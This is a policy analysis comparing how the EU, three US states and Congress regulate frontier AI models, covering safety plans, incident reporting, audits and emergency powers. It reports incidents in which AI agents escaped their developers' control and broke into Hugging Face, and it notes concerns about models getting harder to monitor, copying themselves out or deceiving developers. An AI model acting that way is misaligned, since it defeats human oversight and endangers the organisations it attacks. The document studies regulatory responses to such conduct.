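Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This goes further than company plans that lack a condition for halting development, but each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

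In the model report, the company explains in detail why it judges the risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail, so the report resembles a safety case. The company must also supply all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, a description of its safeguards and their limits, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

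The weak point of this review is that the company can submit the model report on release day, although the AI Office sees the framework months earlier in this example. A company launching its second or third model will already have a framework on file, so the report may be the only substantial new document, and officials may first read it when millions of people can already use the model.

### Outside testers, incidents and updates

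Under the Code, independent outsiders as well as the company's own staff are supposed to test the model for systemic risks before release. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that went through the process, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception is reasonable while few qualified evaluators exist, but it gives companies little reason to help more of them get started.

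After release, signatories give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections give the evaluators an advantage over the American auditors described earlier, who will report to a committee of the company's board.

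If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Further reports follow at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

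The company may also have to update the model report early after a serious incident or a change in capabilities. Each new version of a framework or report needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Given Zhu's findings on how developers describe their own revisions, the AI Office would be wise to compare the versions itself.

The public sees less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

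### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected to the other chapters as harmful to innovation, and must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

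Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. In practice the Code is therefore the benchmark for Meta too. Even for signers, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

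### The AI Office's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do through the AI Office | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its purpose and legal basis |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Ordering safeguards against a systemic risk requires serious concern based on an evaluation |
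| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and these powers began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

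In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. It did not change the enforcement date for the largest models. The AI Office now also has exclusive responsibility for a product built on a general-purpose model if the same company makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A further regulation, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. It covers how companies must provide access to a model, and lets them see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

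### Whether the AI Office approves a framework

Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a developer to wait for permission. The Code does require the developer to have "confirmed" its framework before release. The glossary defines this as approval under the applicable governance procedures, which are the developer's own. The AI Office gets access to the framework afterwards.

Under the rules on outside testing, a model can serve as the safe reference for a later one if the company judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office "has received" its model report. The Office does not need to have read the report or agreed with it.

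The EU therefore reaches the fourth step on the ladder of government powers, ordering changes, and it can also remove a model from the market after its release. But officials bear the burden of proof. They normally have to gather information, evaluate the model and establish a serious concern before they can order new safeguards against a systemic risk.

Informal pressure could narrow the gap. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, and a company that expects to deal with its regulator for years has good reason to fix a framework that officials dislike. A major developer delaying a release because the AI Office objected to its framework would be evidence that developers need the office's approval in practice, but no such case is publicly known.

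### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients, though better sources don't confirm the figure.

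The intrusions at Hugging Face and three other organisations soon became the main test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

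*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

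In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after the powers took effect, officials had asked questions but had not publicly opened a formal case, ordered a change or fined anyone. By comparison, the US Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline in three days, but Anthropic had far less opportunity to answer.

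If the Commission brings a case, it will have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

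The Commission's argument looks stronger for models already on the market, such as OpenAI's flagship model Sol, one of the two involved in the Hugging Face case (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), than for models the company never meant to release. Signatories promised in the Code to manage risks during development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU's rules have a serious gap for incidents like the summer's.

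### Access to Mythos

The EU also negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos, the model the company had withheld from the public in April. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August. The article contrasts these negotiations with OpenAI's readier offer of access.

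Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by the start of June, Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations test the model. The two sides then had to agree on secure access. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, following the American export restrictions (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

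The terms aren't public, and the access seems to rest on an agreement with Anthropic rather than the AI Office's power to demand it. ENISA's job is to help defend European networks, so its tests are closer to the early access in the June executive order than to a review of Anthropic's safety plan. The episode also showed that a decision in Washington could delay a European agency's access to an American model for weeks, and the Act can't remove that dependence.

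### What national security leaves to member states

Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act therefore does not affect member states' powers in this area, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still meet the Act's ordinary requirements for the public version.

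The AI Office can ask how a developer protects its model weights, because a stolen model endangers the public. But national governments remain responsible for intelligence on who is trying to steal the weights, staff vetting, classified weapons tests and military use. In France, for instance, the defence and national security secretariat helps steer INESIA, the country's AI evaluation institute. Other member states may have much less expertise, and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA that could provide it.

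A European government also has little power over a laboratory in California, where it can't vet staff or inspect buildings. And the Code lets companies redact a model report where national-security law requires it. If the NSA classified its assessment of an American model, the AI Office might receive a report without the most important test result. But a framework must describe whether and how governments influence the decision to proceed, so a company in the White House's voluntary scheme would presumably have to tell the EU about the scheme.

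### Burden, vagueness and staffing

Other companies share Meta's and xAI's complaint about the burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused then, but later proposed the delays for high-risk systems that became the Omnibus. For the largest models, it argues that signing the Code gives companies more legal certainty and less paperwork than proving compliance by other means. The Code also lets smaller companies write less detailed reports. The complaint is hard to believe from the biggest developers, which already run most of these tests, but more plausible from a smaller company just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

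A better objection is that the Code is vague. It requires many measures to be "appropriate" and lets the company decide how much risk is "acceptable". Its drafters answer that safety methods are still changing, so the Code requires companies to keep up with the state of the art instead of setting a fixed list of tests. This is a good answer about methods but a weaker one about acceptable risk, because how much danger the public should bear is a political question that better tests won't settle. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, adds that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results itself.

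Reading every framework, model report and incident report, and noticing what a company has left out, is work for permanent staff. Stan counted 36 staff in July in the unit responsible for evaluating the models. Outside experts can spot a problem or help design a test. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it already had a panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) introduced in June. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

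## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. All three laws are milder than SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

### The bill that failed

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

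SB 1047 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a new state board would have had to approve regulations under the bill before they took effect. The bill was not a licensing law, because the board would not have approved individual companies' plans and the attorney general would have enforced the ban in court.

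OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Critics argued that a developer can't control what other people do with a model, especially one that anyone can download and modify. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That reason looks weak in hindsight, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold that exempts more companies from its main duties. Opposition from the industry and his own party probably mattered more, though he didn't say so.

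Newsom also asked a group of experts, Bommasani and colleagues, for advice. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they say. SB 53 drew on their report but kept more of the disclosure than of the outside checking. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

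### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the EU's does. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

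California's SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing the smaller ones' duties.

The plan has to address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The developer must describe how it:

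- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- applies protections, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- secures unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting round its oversight
- draws on recognised standards, governs the process internally and updates the plan

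When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.

The developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full text to the state, whereas the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted framework.

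California's SB 53 goes further than the White House's June order on internal deployment. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule". The office therefore learns about models before the public can use them, but only what the developer chooses to include, and the law gives it no power to test the models.

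The incident-reporting rules are the weakest part of SB 53. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied the weights of the best American model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not normally require the company to tell California. The EU's code requires signatories to report the same theft within five days. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts under SB 53, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

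Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is 0.005% of revenue per violation, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a penalty of this size is unlikely to worry a company that spends billions on computing.

### How New York and Illinois differ

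New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the text similar to California's law. Neither state's governor accepted the provision that would have let a court judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

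Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the three laws largely share their main definitions, including the 10^26 threshold and the revenue test for large frontier developers. All three also require a published plan that covers internal use, a report with each new model, and incident reports. The table shows the main differences.

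| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Compulsory filings on ownership and business information | No | Yes | Yes |

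The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois laws that pass in the spring normally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

New York is giving the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The state can also write rules under the act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Officials used to supervising banks may read a company's plan more sceptically than an emergency-management agency would, and the power to write rules could let them ask for more detail.

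The audit requirement is Illinois's clearest advance on California's law, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois has no system for licensing auditors. A developer can therefore look for a lenient auditor, as it can under the September commitment in Washington.

### A standard the company writes for itself

All three laws require developers to set their own safety standards and make those standards legally binding. In California, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

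Suppose a company's plan promises outside testing before the release of any model that can find unknown flaws in major software. If the company skips the tests, the attorney general can sue without proving that the model was dangerous or hurt anyone. This improves on the voluntary plans of 2023 and 2024, which a company could ignore without legal consequences.

Suppose the plan promises only that senior staff will "consider" outside testing, and they decide against it after a ten-minute discussion. The company has kept its promise. The state could sue if the plan left out a required topic or if the company misled the public about it, and officials could criticise the plan in public. But SB 53 doesn't let them order a stricter threshold, demand another test or delay the release.

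This mechanism gives developers a reason to write vague plans, because precise promises are easier to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and its plan seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI defended the release by arguing that its own wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods.

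A company can also keep some promises out of the binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This can have an advantage, since a company may promise more when it can't be fined for falling short. But anyone relying on an Anthropic promise needs to check which document contains it to know whether it is binding.

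Developers may also weaken their plans. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the justification. Given Zhu's findings, the state should check these justifications against the old text.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": rules written too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies disclose evidence and letting government verify it. This overstates the government's ability to verify, because the law doesn't require audits or give the government power to test models. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office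 of Emergency Services, which suggests that few people know the subject well.

The study treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. When companies write their own standards, how much the law can enforce depends on how detailed those standards are. California still hadn't settled the level of detail ten months after SB 53 took effect, which was a serious gap.

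The public can read the companies' plans and model reports, but almost nothing of what the state has received. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must report annually on incidents from January 2027, but its first report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many incidents developers reported in 2026, or whether every company sent its summaries on time.

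The best evidence on how SB 53 has worked is an incident it did not cover. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said that the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. That seems right, because nobody died or was injured. SB 1047 would probably have covered the intrusion, since it defined an incident by an increased risk of critical harm and did not require an injury. Wiener now says that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. Even OpenAI asked in August that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

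Employees could tell the state about incidents that companies don't have to report, but SB 53 protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces SB 53's narrow coverage to late amendments.

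California instead acted against OpenAI through an investigation and lawsuit by Attorney General Rob Bonta. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

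The claims Smalley describes rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of violating its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 punishes. If Bonta had to use general business law for the most serious AI incident of the year, SB 53 was probably inadequate for the case. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

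*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, is more favourable to this approach. It calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi agrees that SB 53 is a sensible first step but wants the government to receive more information on serious incidents, and a stronger system of outside evaluation. The Hugging Face case shows that California set the trigger for disclosure much too high, but it doesn't refute AEI's argument, since a duty to report that intrusion would also have been a transparency rule.

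### California's second attempt

On 18 September Newsom asked for proposals to strengthen the law. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to study four changes: placing independent auditors inside laboratories, having outsiders verify safety plans, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

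The resulting recommendations, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), went further. They call for the state to set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Baseline standards would directly address the problem of a company faithfully following a weak plan, because companies could no longer choose how little to promise.

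None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. He did sign SB 813 in September, which sets up a system for recognising independent auditors, called independent verification organizations. The state must publish its criteria for recognising them by 1 May 2027. But nothing yet requires a developer to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of a company's computation that could go to AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but says that a year earlier he would have rejected one like SB 27 as too likely to go wrong in practice. Unless a bill passes as an urgent measure with a two-thirds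 vote, it would normally take effect in January 2028, a long wait given how quickly the models are improving.

### Fifty states or one rule

The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. The federal reviews of 2026 are voluntary and follow an unpublished framework, so without the state laws, no American law would require developers to publish a safety plan. California is also a natural place to start because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to Newsom's order. In December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed an attempt to override state AI laws through the Federal Communications Commission, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). States can also improve on one another's laws, as New York and Illinois did when they shortened the usual reporting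 deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

The three state laws on frontier models show little sign so far of the patchwork of conflicting rules that companies and their allies warn about. The laws share most of their definitions, and a company can meet all three ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The warning has more force for California's new proposals. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a Californian limit on AI research could slow development for the whole country, although people in other states had no vote on it. The developer could also move the research, and the danger it poses, to another state such as Texas.

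National security is a better reason for a federal rule, because state agencies normally lack access to both classified intelligence and the NSA's expertise. The EU's AI Office normally has the same limitation.

Parts of SB 53 favor uniform rules. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state rule, provided the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. It also bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and the companies would like Congress to restrict the states in the same way. A draft bill in Congress would suspend state laws on model development for three years. The public would lose little if the federal duties were at least as strong as the state ones, but replacing the state laws with a voluntary scheme would leave companies free to drop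 their plans again.

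## Bills in Congress to approve or block frontier AI development

No federal statute lets an official refuse permission for an AI model, but since 2024 members of Congress have written several bills that would. Under the first, a government office would review models before release and could refuse permission. The bills of mid-2026 relied on published safety plans and private assessors, and the newest add a general power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

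### From a licence to a veto

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model. The proposal covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the proposal but wrongly lists it as enacted.

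The developer would notify an overseer before training, protect the model from theft, build in safeguards against those four dangers, and pass an evaluation to get the licence. Licences would come in tiers, so anyone might download a low-risk model while only vetted customers could use a riskier one. The senators left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of existing ones.

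In December 2024 they and a fifth senator, Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill based on the framework, S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and a developer would have dealt with the office in four steps:

1. During development, the company follows federal standards for red-team testing and cybersecurity, and reports on how it does so.
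2. Before release, it runs an evaluation that the office has designed and sends in the results with a written notice.
3. The office may then open a review. It scores the results against a standard rubric and can demand more material. It has 90 days from accepting the notice, and five more to announce the result.
4. If the office prohibits release, it has to explain why. The company can ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, and each of those can take another 90 days.

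The office could refuse a model only if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Its evaluation had to measure how much the model increased those risks compared with what a person could do without it. The office could not refuse a model because it deceived its developer or because the company had a poor safety plan.

S. 5616 was weaker than the framework because it dropped the notice before training and replaced the licence with a veto. The bill bans the release of a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not require a company to wait while the office reviews the results. The secretary could have added a waiting period by regulation. Without one, a company could have released its model on the day it submitted the results, before the office had reviewed them.

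The review also applied only to models that left the developer's custody. OpenAI's internal research model in the Hugging Face case would therefore have been subject to the testing standards but not to a release review.

The bill would have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day and up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model. It lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the senators introduced it. Romney, its lead sponsor, retired from the Senate.

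In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme at the Energy Department before releasing an advanced model. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

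### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it covered topics from workforce training to international standards. The first part of the draft dealt with frontier models and borrowed heavily from the state laws.

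According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan covering both internal and public use, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by CAISI.

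The IVO would check both whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The second check goes beyond California's SB 53, which a company can satisfy by following a weak plan.

The draft gave no official the power to stop a model. The federal and state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders against violations. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed at model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

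### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, which had three sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that now comes with "a big stick". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

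| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan, get a yearly compliance audit, register, and send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
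| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research, which a supporter praises in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte), but the bill's upper tiers also require revenue. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety plan. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model.

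The IVO asks whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion, so a developer that could show $20 billion in expected benefits would pass. The test is explicit, unlike the EU code's "acceptable" risk, which each company defines for itself. But a developer can always forecast large benefits, and the people exposed to the disaster may not receive them.

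At least every six months, an IVO would report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would give its opinion of the plan a week later. The company would have to publish a redacted report.

All this would put pressure on a careless company, but the bill wouldn't require it to make the fixes. The company could be fined for not answering the IVO, but apparently not for an honest answer that the IVO thought inadequate.

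According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, safety plans must conform to minimum requirements that the government sets. The bill's text is less clear. Section 3 tells a new under secretary of commerce to write such requirements, but section 4, which contains the duty to have a plan and the penalty for breaking it, doesn't refer to them. A court might well read the two sections together, though one added sentence would settle whether plans must meet the requirements.

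Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the risk must be present or impending.

If the secretary served an order on 1 March, the deadlines would run as follows.

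| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds there is no time |
| 11 March | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the company asked on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

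A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new written finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for ten years. The order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

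This procedure would limit the government too. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June with a private letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to publish each final order with reasons and send every order to Congress within three days. No official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still cite foreign access as its concern and use export controls again.

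The bill would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control in the Hugging Face intrusion within 72 hours, whether or not anybody was hurt, whereas the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. But an emergency order would have been difficult to justify, because the intrusion came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. When an IVO finds a plan inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the government could demand more assessments but could not require changes.

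The July text also has no specific rule for automated AI research, in which models develop their successors. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track this research. Congressman Whitesides's office says that bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

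### The summer's incidents and the Senate

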